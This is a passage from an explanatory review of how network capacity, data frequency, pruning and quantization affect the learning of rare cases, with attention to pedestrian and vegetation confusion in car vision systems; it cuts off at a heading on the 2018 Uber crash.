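The theory also predicts that the minimum frequency at which a model will store a fact is proportional to 1/M^(1+α), where M is the model's capacity and α describes how quickly the error on web text falls as models grow. In an experiment with 10,000 biographies of varying frequency, Gu and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.15, fairly close to the predicted 1.28. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that appear about one-fourteenth as often.

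Thresholds also appeared when they replaced the biographies with a simple skill, calculating the slope of a line between two points. This skill is closer to the rare tasks that Huang and colleagues studied, where a model has to learn a rule and apply it to new cases.

The knapsack theory assumes that training finds the best use of a limited capacity, but it doesn't explain how training gets there. The update-and-forget loop describes that process, which could keep a model from retaining the rare task even when the best solution would include it.

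### When more examples can replace a larger model

Both studies found that making a task more frequent in the training data can substitute for enlarging the model. In the two-task example, a network of width 4 learns the rare task once it makes up more than 1/17 (5.9%) of the data. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding examples may teach a particular skill more efficiently than adding parameters.

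Gu and colleagues achieved a similar effect by removing training data. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies, even when they made up 30% of its training text. When the researchers kept a random 56% of the biographies and showed each one more often, accuracy rose to 40% with little loss of general ability. When they kept 62.5%, each biography appeared too rarely and accuracy was almost zero.

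These results make joint training harder to interpret as a test of capacity. A network that learns two tasks from mixed data has enough capacity for both, but one that fails to learn the rarer task may also have enough. The rare task may make up so little of the mixture that using capacity on other data lowers the training loss more. An engineer can check by raising the rare task's share of the data. If the same network then learns the task and performs almost as well on the rest, it already had enough capacity.

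As the capacity argument holds, different tasks compete for the same parameters, and this competition can damage what a network has learned. That damage does not prove that the network had no capacity left. In these experiments, network width, task frequency and task complexity together determined which tasks the network retained.

Huang and colleagues present their explanation as one of several compatible ones. A larger network can also represent more complicated solutions and may make better use of each example. They note that other training methods can help a network of the same size learn several tasks, for instance by removing the part of one task's update that conflicts with another's. Their language-model tests stopped at 4 billion parameters and used two artificial tasks of three words each. Neither study tested a perception network, whose rare cases share many features with common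 ones. For example, a child half hidden by a bin still has a child's head and legs. The tasks in the toy network shared nothing, so they competed as strongly as possible.

Adding examples works best when engineers know which rare case they care about. The shares of a training mixture add up to 100%, so increasing the share of one case reduces the share left for the others. This reduction is small for a single hazard but much larger for thousands. If driving requires more separate features than the network's width can hold, changing the mixture can only change which features the network lacks.

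## What image classifiers lose when they are pruned or quantized

Engineers often compress a network before installing it in a car, phone or satellite, to make it smaller or reduce the computing power it needs. Both versions have the same task and usually the same training data, so comparing them is a fairly direct way to measure the effect of losing capacity. In image classifiers, overall accuracy often barely changes, but much of the loss is on rare and unusual images. This fits the capacity argument, though the damage also depends on which weights the engineers remove and whether they retrain the network afterwards.

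### Why deployed networks are small

A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so a large network may produce a better label too late to be useful. Memory and power are also limited. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) attributes the popularity of pruning and quantization to these limits.

In *Controlling Autonomous Vehicles in Pedestrian Spaces Using Neural Networks*, Rafeh, Rafe and Barham (2026) encountered these problems with a simulated vehicle on footpaths, where delivery robots and self-driving e-scooters might operate. They drove a vehicle manually in the video game Grand Theft Auto V and recorded 18,000 images, each with the driver's action. They then trained three networks of similar design but different widths to predict when to accelerate, brake, turn left or turn right. They measured performance by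 AUROC, the chance that a network scores an image where the driver took a given action higher than one where the driver didn't. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Parameters | Mean AUROC after 15 passes through the data | After 60 passes | Ran in real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70.9 million | 0.822 | 0.875 | No |
| 17.7 million | 0.809 | 0.863 | No |
| 4.4 million | 0.788 | 0.837 | Yes |

The larger networks predicted better, but the available graphics processor and memory could run only the smallest one live. However, cutting the parameters sixteenfold lowered the score by less than 0.04, and the smallest network did better after 60 training passes than the largest did after 15.

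In the live simulation, the smallest network handled simple turns and braking but struggled at crowded intersections. It also relied heavily on a mini-map in the corner of the image, sometimes at the expense of visible obstacles. The training data may have caused this reliance, since the images for all three networks included the mini-map. Rafeh and colleagues couldn't test a larger network live, so it is unknown whether one would have driven better.

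### Pruning, quantization and distillation

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero. The device then doesn't need to store them, and suitable hardware can skip the calculations with them. The simplest method removes the weights closest to zero. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, so a network of 25 million weights has 2.5 million left at 90% sparsity.

Quantization keeps all the weights but rounds each one to fit in fewer bits. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, 8 bits allow 256 values about 0.008 apart, while 4 bits allow only 16 values about 0.13 apart, so weights of 0.30 and 0.35 become the same number. Morris and colleagues measured about 3.6 bits of storage per parameter in small transformers, so rounding to 8 bits may leave room for everything a network has learned, while 4 bits would be close to the limit.

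Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate the scores of a large one, the teacher. The teacher might score a picture 0.7 for pedestrian, 0.25 for cyclist and 0.05 for tree, which gives the student more information than the label "pedestrian" alone. But the student can also inherit the teacher's faults. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports from earlier research that biased teachers pass on their biases.

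A device with little memory can hold either a compressed large model or a model that was small from the start. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compared a large model with about 7.6 billion parameters at 4 bits to a small one with 0.5 billion at 16 bits. The small model needed less than a quarter of the memory and correctly answered 47.8% of a set of questions about images, compared with 55.6% for the large one. On one set of photographs, Erol also asked both models whether an object was absent when it was present. The small model wrongly said yes every time, and the large one did so 14% of the time. Erol points out that the models differ in design as well as size and precision, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the results.

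### Which images pruned classifiers get wrong

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues began to study which images classifiers label differently when pruned. Even without pruning, networks that start from different random weights disagree about some images, so the team trained many full and pruned networks. They picked out the images whose most common label differed between the two groups. For example, a picture counts if 27 of 30 full networks label it "pedestrian" and 18 of 30 pruned ones label it "tree". It would not count if 16 of the pruned networks still labeled it "pedestrian".

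The pruned classifiers kept their overall accuracy, but most of the loss was concentrated in a few classes and atypical images, according to the summary in *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026). Many of the disputed images were unusual or noisy, and people also found them harder to classify. Hooker and colleagues (2020) report that pruning disproportionately damages features that are underrepresented in the data and amplifies existing bias on the affected images.

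These experiments used large networks that are now several years old, but a recent study of medical images found a similar pattern. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) used two sets of images with very uneven class sizes. One contained 78,506 chest X-rays for training, of which 44,625 showed no disease and 88 showed the rarest condition. The other contained 21,532 pictures of skin lesions, with 10,944 of the most common type and 203 of the rarest. They pruned two standard image networks, with 25.6 million and 8 million parameters, in steps of 5% up to 95% sparsity.

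Average precision, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, generally fell by at least a fifth at a lower sparsity for rare classes than for common ones. Rare classes also lost more average precision at 95% sparsity. Both trends held for all four pruning methods, though not for every class.

Pruning weights at random quickly ruined performance on all classes. Pruning the smallest weights did little harm at first, but performance collapsed suddenly at high sparsity. The most successful method, SNIP, estimates how much the training error depends on each weight and keeps those it depends on most. Performance declined gradually with SNIP, and some classes improved at low to moderate sparsity.

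The term "long-tail forgetting", which Khalid and colleagues use for this loss, fits only some of their experiments. They applied random and smallest-weight pruning to networks that had already learned the diseases. With SNIP and a related method, GraSP, they pruned networks trained on general photographs and then trained them on the medical images. These networks could not forget the rare diseases because they had not learned them before pruning. They learned the rare classes less well afterwards, much as narrow language models failed to retain rare tasks.

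### Why rare cases depend on stored examples

Vitaly Feldman's theory of the long tail is one explanation for this pattern. In most classes, some kinds of image are common and many others are rare. The class "bird", for example, contains many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats each class as a mixture of such subgroups and assumes that a network can't reliably label images from a subgroup until it has seen at least one example from it.

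To make "memorize" precise, he compares networks trained with and without one example:

memorization = (chance of labelling the example correctly after training with it) − (chance after training without it).

If a network labels a picture of a person in a bear costume correctly 95% of the time when trained on it and 20% of the time when trained without it, the picture's score is 0.75. A picture of a typical pedestrian scores close to zero, because the network can learn to label it correctly from the other pictures of pedestrians.

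Suppose a dataset has n images and a subgroup makes up about 1/n of all images in the world. The dataset will often contain exactly one example of that subgroup, and memorizing its label raises accuracy on new images by about 1/n. If the example is an outlier that will never recur, memorizing it doesn't improve accuracy. The two cases can't be distinguished from a single example, so a network can get close to the lowest possible error only by memorizing both kinds of example.

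A small calculation shows how losing these examples affects accuracy. Suppose a network is trained on 10,000 images with two possible labels. Common subgroups make up 90% of images, and a general rule labels them all correctly. The other 10% come from 1,000 equally rare subgroups, so each image has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from any particular one. No rule predicts the labels of these rare subgroups. By chance, about 368 of them don't appear in the training data, 368 appear once and 264 appear more often. Suppose the full network stores the label of every subgroup it has seen, while the compressed one loses the labels of those it saw only once and has to guess.

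| Images | Share of new images | Full network correct | Compressed network correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common subgroups | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Rare, seen more than once | 2.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Rare, seen once | 3.7% | 100% | 50% |
| Rare, never seen | 3.7% | 50% | 50% |
| All | 100% | 98.2% | 96.3% |

Overall accuracy drops by less than two points, but the network's predictions are now no better than guesses for every subgroup that appeared only once in training. Forgetting one such subgroup lowers average accuracy by only 0.005 points. A compression method that preserves average accuracy will therefore remove what the network learned about many rare subgroups before it damages the rule for the common ones.

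Feldman made a similar calculation with ten labels and 5,000 subgroups, in which the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. Limiting the memorization score to 0.5 adds at least 1.5 percentage points of error when there are 50,000 training examples and 3.5 points when there are 10,000. If a dataset combines two populations of these sizes, the same limit adds more than twice as much error for the smaller one. He lists compression among the techniques that impose such a limit, but says his account of how they do so is somewhat simplistic.

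Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. Retraining a network without each image in turn would have taken far too long, so they trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of ImageNet. They calculated a memorization score for each image by comparing the networks trained on it with those that weren't. About 32% of the training images scored at least 0.3. Removing all of these lowered accuracy on new images by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random.

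That difference is modest, but Feldman and Zhang also found direct evidence that single examples matter. For 1,298 test images, or 2.6% of the test set, exactly one training image changed the chance of a correct answer by at least 15 percentage points, their threshold for a large effect. In most of the pairs they looked at, the two images looked alike. A network that loses the stored training image would probably misclassify the paired test image more often.

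*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that stored examples can help a network beyond their own subgroup, by helping it handle combinations of rare features. But a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical results carry over to typical datasets. The rare cases in the example above, like those in Huang and colleagues' toy network, shared nothing with the common ones. Rare pedestrians do share features with ordinary ones, so a network may label them correctly without having stored each case.

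### Did the pruned networks run out of room?

Even the most heavily pruned networks seem to have had room for all the labels. Eight types of skin lesion take 3 bits per label, so the 21,532 training labels come to about 65,000 bits. The smaller of Khalid and colleagues' networks keeps roughly 400,000 weights at 95% sparsity. At Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter, those weights could hold 800,000 bits, about twelve times what the labels need. This estimate is as rough as the earlier one for ImageNet, but it gives no reason to think that the labels of rare classes were lost for lack of space.

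Khalid and colleagues suggest a different reason. Common diseases appear so often in training that a network may develop several overlapping ways to recognise them, some of which survive pruning. It may recognise a rare disease through only a few connections, and a general pruning rule can easily remove an essential one. On this account, the rare class is fragile even in a network with spare capacity.

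The differences between pruning methods support this explanation. At a given sparsity, every method leaves the same number of weights, yet SNIP preserved far more than random pruning, so the number of weights can't account for the whole loss. However, only the SNIP and GraSP networks trained on the medical images after pruning, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that training from the effect of which weights were kept.

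Recovery through retraining is an important objection to the capacity explanation, because a network that recovers at the same size still had enough capacity. *ReplaceMe* (2025) describes a way to compress CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them with text. Without retraining, the compressed model nearly matched the original at 13% compression but did worse at higher levels. Light training after pruning can improve the results further. In *Visual Detector Compression via Location-Aware Discriminant Analysis* (2025), some pruned object detectors outperformed the originals on KITTI, a set of road scenes. One gained 0.6 percentage points in mean average precision after losing 65% of its parameters. The detectors could not be pruned as much on COCO, a more varied collection of everyday scenes.

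Mean scores like these don't show whether rare cases recovered as well. The SNIP and GraSP networks had full opportunity to learn to use their remaining weights, but their performance on rare classes still declined earlier and further. Hooker's networks could also recover, because they were pruned gradually during training and removed weights could return. These results are the strongest evidence that fewer weights mean worse results on rare classes. But Khalid and colleagues kept the natural class frequencies in training and gave rare classes no extra emphasis, so the remaining capacity went mainly to the common ones. It is not known whether emphasizing the rare classes would have prevented their decline at the same sparsity.

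Some damage comes from an avoidable mistake in pruning. *Input-Layer Starvation* examined small networks that detect attacks on internet-connected devices. Pruning every layer by the same rule left their small input layers with too few connections. This flaw caused most of the harm to particular classes, and pruning itself caused a smaller part. The paper doesn't extend this conclusion to large image networks. Those networks have thousands of weights in their first layers, which standard pruning software leaves intact.

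### What rounding does to detectors and vision-language models

Quantization leaves every connection in place, and 8-bit quantization often does little measurable harm. *CropCop* (2026) quantized a classifier for 120 classes of plant health. Accuracy fell from 98.51% to 98.46%. Balanced accuracy, which gives rare and common classes equal weight, fell about ten times as much, from 96.68% to 96.20%. We would expect this difference if rare classes suffered most, but both changes are small enough to be due to chance. The loss was concentrated at the boundaries between a few classes.

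*AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026) reports a larger drop in a ship detector for satellites, whose average precision fell from 86% to 81% after quantization and installation on the satellite hardware. The detector found about 8 percentage points fewer of the ships but didn't raise more false alarms. Lowering the score needed to report a ship could largely compensate, without changing the weights. Its ability to tell types of ship apart declined more, and a few rare types accounted for much of that loss.

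Large vision-language models react less predictably. Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, applied 16 quantization methods to 10 CLIP-style models. In nearly 40% of the 8-bit evaluations, the models' confidence matched their accuracy better than before, and quantization sometimes improved accuracy too. They think rounding masks fine detail, so the models rely more on coarse features that survive noise. The same change hurt performance on data unlike the training data. It also made the models depend more on misleading associations, such as recognising an animal by its usual background. Recognising a person in an unusual place is a similar problem.

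Bouguerra and colleagues also measured the models' spare capacity by checking how well they still worked when some weights were switched off at random. This measure closely predicted the damage from simple quantization (correlation 0.91). A smaller model trained on carefully filtered pictures withstood quantization better than a larger one trained on noisy web data, possibly because the noise had used up the larger model's capacity. Junk text similarly reduced the number of facts that Allen-Zhu and Li's language models could store.

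Speeding up a model can harm particular groups even when its weights and their precision are unchanged. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) tested methods that discard half of the pieces into which a model divides a picture. With five of six standard methods, accuracy on the worst-affected group fell by no more than about 7% of its original value, and with two of these it rose slightly. But with one method that used the text to choose which pieces to keep, it fell by 37%.

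The pattern from image classifiers, losing rare knowledge first, does not hold for every kind of network. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) applied 11 compression methods to three language models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and found that common knowledge declined proportionally more than rare knowledge. The compressed models still knew common facts best, and they may have known so few rare ones before compression that they had little to lose.

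### Ambiguous images and hidden losses

Full and compressed networks sometimes disagree on images that have no clear right answer. If a picture shows both a desk and a computer, a switch from one label to the other does no harm. If the official label is wrong, the compressed network may have improved. A count of disagreements therefore exaggerates the damage.

Feldman's theory predicts that such images will be among those affected, because a network can't distinguish a mislabelled example from a valid rare one and has to store both. Consistent with this, Feldman and Zhang found unusual, mislabelled and unrecognisable pictures among the images with high memorization scores. Ambiguity thus explains some of the disagreements, but the rest aren't necessarily harmless. In the medical study, average precision fell for known diseases, and changed predictions on unclear images can't alone explain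 that.

Small shifts in the scores can also change close decisions without the network losing a stored example. If a network scores one label 0.51 and another 0.49, a change of just over 0.02 in either score can swap their order. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026) measured such shifts in vision-language models that answer yes-or-no questions. In one model, LLaVA, the average shift was eight times as large at 4 bits as at 8 bits. An accuracy test checks only the answer with the higher score, so it misses these shifts until the answer changes.

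Accuracy can stay nearly constant while many answers change. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study of quantized language models in which 5% to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong, although accuracy fell by less than 2%. For example, if 6% of answers go from right to wrong and 4% go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 2 points.

Engineers can find such losses, even when average accuracy is good, by testing each class or subgroup separately. But rare classes also have few test images, which makes their measured accuracy imprecise. Several classes in the *CropCop* test had only 7 to 30 images, and with 20 images, a drop from 90% to 80% means only two more errors. These tests also miss losses in subgroups that nobody has thought to label, such as people partly hidden by bins.

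## Pedestrians and trees in the vision systems of cars

Car vision systems confuse people with trees, but there is much better evidence that they mistake trees for people than the reverse. Detectors often report a pedestrian where there is only a tree or a pole. They also miss people, though it is less clear how many they label as vegetation. Distance, occlusion and the small share of people in the data can explain many of these errors without any shortage of network capacity. However, larger networks make fewer errors on rare and difficult objects, so limited capacity may well be part of the cause.

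### Trees and poles reported as people

A detector draws a box around each object and gives the object a class and a score. A segmentation network gives a class to every pixel. For either kind, recall is the share of real people that the system finds, and precision is the share of the people it reports who are real.

Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016), in *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, sorted a detector's errors by hand. They ran Checkerboards, one of the best detectors of the time, on 4,024 frames filmed from a car in Los Angeles. At a threshold that allowed one false alarm per ten frames, it raised 402 false alarms and missed 148 people. Most of the false alarms were background mistaken for people, mainly vertical structures, tree leaves and traffic lights. The researchers concluded that detectors needed to use more of the scene above and below a shape to estimate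 its height and detect when it was part of something larger.

Checkerboards calculated fixed features of the image, such as colours and the directions of edges, and passed them to a large set of decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions. It was not a neural network and had no gradient updates, so the confusion could not have come from new training overwriting old weights.

In the same study, people looked for pedestrians in single frames, shown in random order so that they couldn't use motion. When finding about 95% of the pedestrians, the best detectors made ten times as many errors as the people. Most of the images must have contained enough information for the right answer, so ambiguous sensor input can't explain most of those errors.

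Neural detectors also raise false alarms, though they rarely miss a clearly visible person nearby. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, trained 44 detectors, 11 for each of four designs. Their test images included 348 clearly visible people within about 22 metres, the distance they calculated for an emergency stop from 30 kilometres per hour. With a low enough threshold, 37 of the detectors found every one of these people, and the other seven missed only one each. But at these thresholds, even the best detector raised about one false alarm unrelated to any real pedestrian, or "ghost", for every two images.

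The number of ghosts varied greatly between detectors of the same design, which differed only in the random starting values of some weights, so size can't explain the variation. Feifel and colleagues didn't sort the ghosts by the object that caused them, so the number caused by trees is unknown.

Background can contribute to such errors. *Multimodal Urban Tree Detection from Satellite and Street-Level Imagery* (2026) found that the networks it examined for mapping city trees tended to label a pole as a tree when a tree's canopy was behind it. Apparently, an upright shape with leaves above it was enough to produce the label. A person under a branch can look similar, although the study did not test people.

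### People labelled as background

Recent segmentation networks find most pedestrian pixels, even though these are scarce. *Hard-Region Supervision* (Yang, 2026) reports results on driving videos released by Waymo, the self-driving car company. Pedestrians made up 0.59% of the pixels, and the baseline system found 93.7% of those pedestrian pixels with a precision of 92.0%. Its errors were concentrated in rare classes and along the edges of objects, so many of the missed pixels may lie on the outlines of people the system did find.

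Other systems have much lower recall for pedestrians with a similar share of pedestrian pixels. In *HSI-Drive v2.0* (2024), people made up 0.48% of the pixels and vegetation 21.25%, and average recall for people was about 70%. Rarity alone therefore doesn't determine recall, but we can't tell from this comparison what caused the gap, because the cameras, scenes and networks also differed.

The baseline that Yang used also had a design fault. It passed each scene through three modules, and the last module dropped some pixels that the first had correctly labelled as countable objects, such as people and cars. Restoring the first module's labels improved the results. An engineer who saw only the final labels might have blamed the network's size for an error that the last module introduced.

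Some studies do show networks mistaking other objects for vegetation. *Lidar Panoptic Segmentation in an Open World* (2024) trained a network on one set of laser scans and tested it on another. The network confused almost all the classes it knew with vegetation, and it confused known classes with each other more than it did on scans from the original dataset. Its weights stayed the same, so the change of data caused the increase in errors. In *A Spatiotemporal Approach to Tri-Perspective Representation for 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2024), a network that labels the space around a car often mistook bicycles and barriers for vegetation or man-made structures. The paper suggests that this happens because the classes look similar or appear in many different surroundings.

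*An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification* (2022) found that detection scores fell, and the system missed some people, when a person's outline closely matched the background. This resembles the Hopfield network, where similar patterns blurred together long before the memory was full. But if the camera recorded little difference between a dark coat and a hedge, even a larger network would have little information to tell them apart.

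### How class frequency affects the label

Suppose vegetation covers 16% of all pixels and people cover 1%. A network sees a blurred upright shape at the edge of the road, and this evidence is ten times likelier if the pixel belongs to a person than if it belongs to vegetation. To compare the two classes, multiply each one's frequency by the relative likelihood of the evidence:

person: 0.01 × 10 = 0.10

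vegetation: 0.16 × 1 = 0.16

probability of a person = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.16) ≈ 38%.

The evidence strongly favours a person, but vegetation is still the more probable label. Even an ideal classifier with unlimited capacity would choose vegetation if it were designed only to label as many pixels correctly as possible. "Person" would be the more probable label only if the evidence were more than 16 times as likely with a person as with vegetation. With the class shares in *HSI-Drive v2.0*, it would have to be more than 44 times as likely.

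The example is simplified because a real network also uses a pixel's position and surroundings. The relevant frequency is therefore how often people appear in similar positions and surroundings, which may be far above 1% at a crowded crossing.

The choice of label also depends on how bad each mistake would be. At a probability of 38%, it is better to report a person if missing one is more than 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Most people would set that ratio much higher for a car close to the shape.

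*Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019) compares two decision rules on one trained network. The study, a collaboration with Volkswagen, used 20,000 labelled frames of European traffic, including motorways and country roads, in which people made up only 0.22% of the pixels. The usual rule, called the Bayes rule in the paper, picks the most probable class. The maximum-likelihood rule divides each probability by the frequency of its class and picks the class with the largest result. In the example above, this gives 0.38/0.01 = 38 for a person and 0.62/0.16 = 3.9 for vegetation, so the label changes to "person".

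They calculated the frequencies separately for each position in the image. The training images showed no pedestrians near the top, for instance, which could bias a network against finding a person on a street that climbs ahead of the car. On 200 test images, the two rules gave these results for people:

| Measure | Bayes rule | Maximum-likelihood rule |
|---|---|---|
| People missed entirely | 36% | 17% |
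| Average recall | 48.1% | 73.1% |
| Average precision | 61.1% | 37.4% |
| Separate regions labelled as a person (368 in the true labels) | 289 | 857 |

The network's weights were the same under both rules, so for about half of the people missed under the Bayes rule, its scores must have contained some evidence of a person that the rule discarded. This may overstate the evidence, because a single correct pixel was enough to count a person as found, and a rule that labels many more regions as people will find some people by luck. A car that braked for all 857 regions would also stop for many things that weren't people.

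Yang points out that class frequency also affects training, through the same pressure that made narrow language models favour common tasks. Changing the decision rule can't recover a feature that the network never learned.

### Distance, darkness and gaps in the data

The number of pixels available for recognising a person falls quickly with distance. In images from the camera that Feifel and colleagues used, a person 1.7 metres tall is about 190 pixels high at 22 metres. At 88 metres, the same person is about 48 pixels high and covers one-sixteenth of the area. *CorrMem* (2026), which tests segmentation on two driving datasets, attributes lower recall on one of them to its many small and distant pedestrians.

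Small figures in video are often blurred or badly exposed, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that this was why Checkerboards missed them. They measured blur and contrast for each detection and found that neither was linked to a low score. They concluded that the difficulty was the small number of pixels. A higher-resolution camera would help in such cases, and a network that made better use of the figure's surroundings might too.

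When something blocks part of a pedestrian from view, a detector has less visual information to use, even at close range. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022) tested seven detectors on people who were between 0% and 99% hidden. Performance fell as more of the person was hidden, and fell significantly once more than half was.

In the dark, systems tend to miss people but produce few false detections. *MobileOcc* (2025), a dataset for mobile robots, included a manual check of 300 frames from crowded, uncrowded and night-time scenes. Recall was lower at night, while precision stayed high. We expect this from the frequency calculation, because when the evidence weakens, the most probable label is usually the common one. In the worked example, if darkness made the evidence only ten times likelier with a person than with vegetation, instead of 20 times, the label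 would change from "person" to "vegetation" without any change in the network.

Detectors may fail on unusual poses because the training data contains too few of them. Checkerboards often gave low scores to cyclists and to people seen from the side. Zhang and colleagues suggested that this was because most people in the training set were walking along the pavement, parallel to the car, and they proposed adding images of the missing cases. In *Probing the Effect of Selection Bias on Generalization*, Tsotsos and Luo (2021) used a thought experiment to argue that a network may be unable to make up for poses or colours that are poorly represented in training. A larger network would not fill these gaps in the data. But pruned classifiers lost rare classes first even when the data stayed the same, so errors can also depend on both rarity and network size.

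### Why rare cases can be slow to learn

In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, published by Mobileye, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue that more data helps so little with rare cases because updates from common but ambiguous examples drown out what a network learns from rare ones. The article questions the strategy of simply collecting more driving data and ends by pointing readers to Mobileye's own solution. Mobileye sells driver-assistance and self-driving technology, so it has an interest in the article's conclusion, but the mathematics can be checked separately.

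In their toy model, 90% of the examples are of one common type that has two equally correct labels. A driver approaching an obstacle might properly pass it on the left or on the right, for example, but the data shows only the choice that the driver made. The other 10% of examples consist of many rare types, each with one correct label. The model trains on one example at a time, and a given rare type appears with probability p. After T steps, the useful updates for that type add up to about p × T. The updates from the ambiguous examples point in random directions and partly cancel out, leaving noise of about √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions of the input. Dividing one by the other gives

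signal-to-noise ratio ≈ p × √(T × d).

For the signal to match the noise, the number of training examples, T, must be at least about 1/(d × p²), where d is the number of dimensions and p is the fraction of examples that show the rare case. With 1,000 dimensions, a case that appears once in 100,000 examples needs about 10 million training examples, of which 100 show the case. A case ten times rarer needs about 1 billion, of which 1,000 show it. The rarer case needs ten times as many examples of its own because more noise builds up between them.

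The toy network has enough capacity throughout. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct by hand a set of weights that gives the right answer for every rare type, whatever the labels. There is roughly one rare type for each weight in the first layer, so each of those weights has to store about one bit. As in the word-list experiment, a solution exists that training may not reach.

This mechanism resembles the update-and-forget loop that Huang and colleagues found in narrow networks. Widening the network stopped that loop, but ambiguous labels always leave some error, so the common examples keep disturbing the weights however wide the network is.

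But in the hand-built solution, the units for rare types stay off when a common example appears, and a unit that is off receives no update from that example. The noise might therefore stop reaching those units once training had separated them from the common type. The article doesn't show how long that would take, and it includes no measurements from driving. The theory fits a choice between two safe manoeuvres better than pedestrian labels, since a clearly visible person has only one correct class. Labels for blurred or distant shapes may be ambiguous enough for it to apply.

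### Confusion caused by other objects in the image

In the elephant experiment, a pasted object disturbed the detection of others while the network's weights stayed the same. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, measured how often this happened by moving pasted objects around 29 images in small steps and comparing the boxes for the original objects before and after pasting. Using a threshold of 50% average overlap between matching boxes, they found that 20.6% of the pasted positions affected the original detections. The figure fell to 4.5% when they excluded positions where the pasted object covered part of another. Most of the disruption therefore occurred with occlusion, but pasting also affected some objects that the pasted object did not cover.

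A second test showed that surrounding pixels can change a label. A detector had labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. Rosenfeld and colleagues blanked everything outside the cat's box, and the label stayed the same. When they also blanked the background inside the box, the label changed to "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". Detectors combine features from a rectangular area, and each feature may depend on pixels well outside that area, so the background gets mixed in with the object.

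Rosenfeld and colleagues call this "feature interference", but it differs from the interference that causes forgetting. Forgetting damages the network's weights, which stay damaged from one image to the next, whereas confusion from a nearby object disappears once that object's pixels are gone. To find out whether a tree caused a car to miss the person in front of it, engineers could therefore blank out the tree and run the same network again. If the network still misses the person, they can test an earlier version to see whether later training did the damage.

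The experiment doesn't show whether capacity contributes to this confusion. The pasted objects had unnaturally sharp edges, which may have caused detection errors. A step that removes overlapping boxes may also have let a change in one object's detection affect another's. Unusual combinations of objects can't be the whole explanation, since copying an object within the same photograph had similar effects.

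Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2026), in *Bound by Semanticity*, argue that handling several objects at once is hard for networks of any size. In their theory, a model must pick out which of n items matches a given one, and it can't distinguish items that are too similar. If a fraction b of all possible items is that similar to any given item, the chance of a correct match is

[1 − (1 − b)ⁿ] / (n × b).

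With b at 10%, the chance is 95% for two items and 65% for ten. For large n, it falls in proportion to 1/n. The paper reports similar limits in a small network, an image network and large vision-language models. But b is an input to the formula, so greater capacity could still help under this theory. If a larger network could reduce b to 1%, the chance for ten items would rise to 96%.

### Enlarging only the network

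The most direct evidence on capacity comes from training networks of different sizes on the same driving data. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this at Waymo in *STELLAR*, using perception networks that combine laser, radar and camera data to locate objects in three dimensions. They widened and deepened the main part of the network to scale it from 25 million to 483 million parameters, and trained on up to about 51 million driving examples.

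Larger networks had a lower final error at every dataset size. The benefit was greatest for the smallest dataset (3.2 million examples) and least for the largest. The capacity argument implies the opposite, since a larger dataset contains more variety and should fill a small network sooner. A likely explanation is that larger networks learn more from each example, which matters most when there are few examples.

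The smaller benefit on large datasets doesn't prove that the small networks had enough capacity. Li and colleagues enlarged only the main part of the network and think the fixed size of the other parts may have limited the largest models. Another program also produced most of the training labels, and the researchers suggest that errors in those labels limited the gains from more data.

Their results on rare and difficult cases support the capacity argument more strongly. Increasing the network from 96 million to 483 million parameters reduced errors on these cases by 25%. We would expect this if smaller networks use their capacity for common objects, as they did in the language-model experiments. But the larger network may also have learned the rare cases faster in a single pass through the data. Training the 96-million-parameter network for longer, or showing it the rare cases more often,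 would help separate the two explanations.

According to Li and colleagues, distillation from a large network can improve the smaller ones too. When it does, the small network had the capacity for a better solution than the one it learned from the labels alone. Yang's result is harder to interpret because Yang changed the training and doubled the number of networks at the same time. Yang trained a second network with extra emphasis on the first one's errors and averaged the two, which helped raise the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes, from 56.8% to 60.8%.

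The Waymo experiment measures errors on broad groups of objects and doesn't separately count people mistaken for trees. To test for that confusion, engineers would need to train networks of several sizes on the same images, keep the decision rule fixed, and count how many people each network labels as vegetation. They would also need to separate the results by distance, lighting and how much of each person is visible. If smaller networks mislabeled clearly visible people even in their training images, and larger ones didn't, limited capacity would be a good explanation. For the blurred shape in the worked example, the count should be the same at every network size, because the image lacks the evidence needed to identify it.

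## The 2018 Uber test-car crash in Tempe

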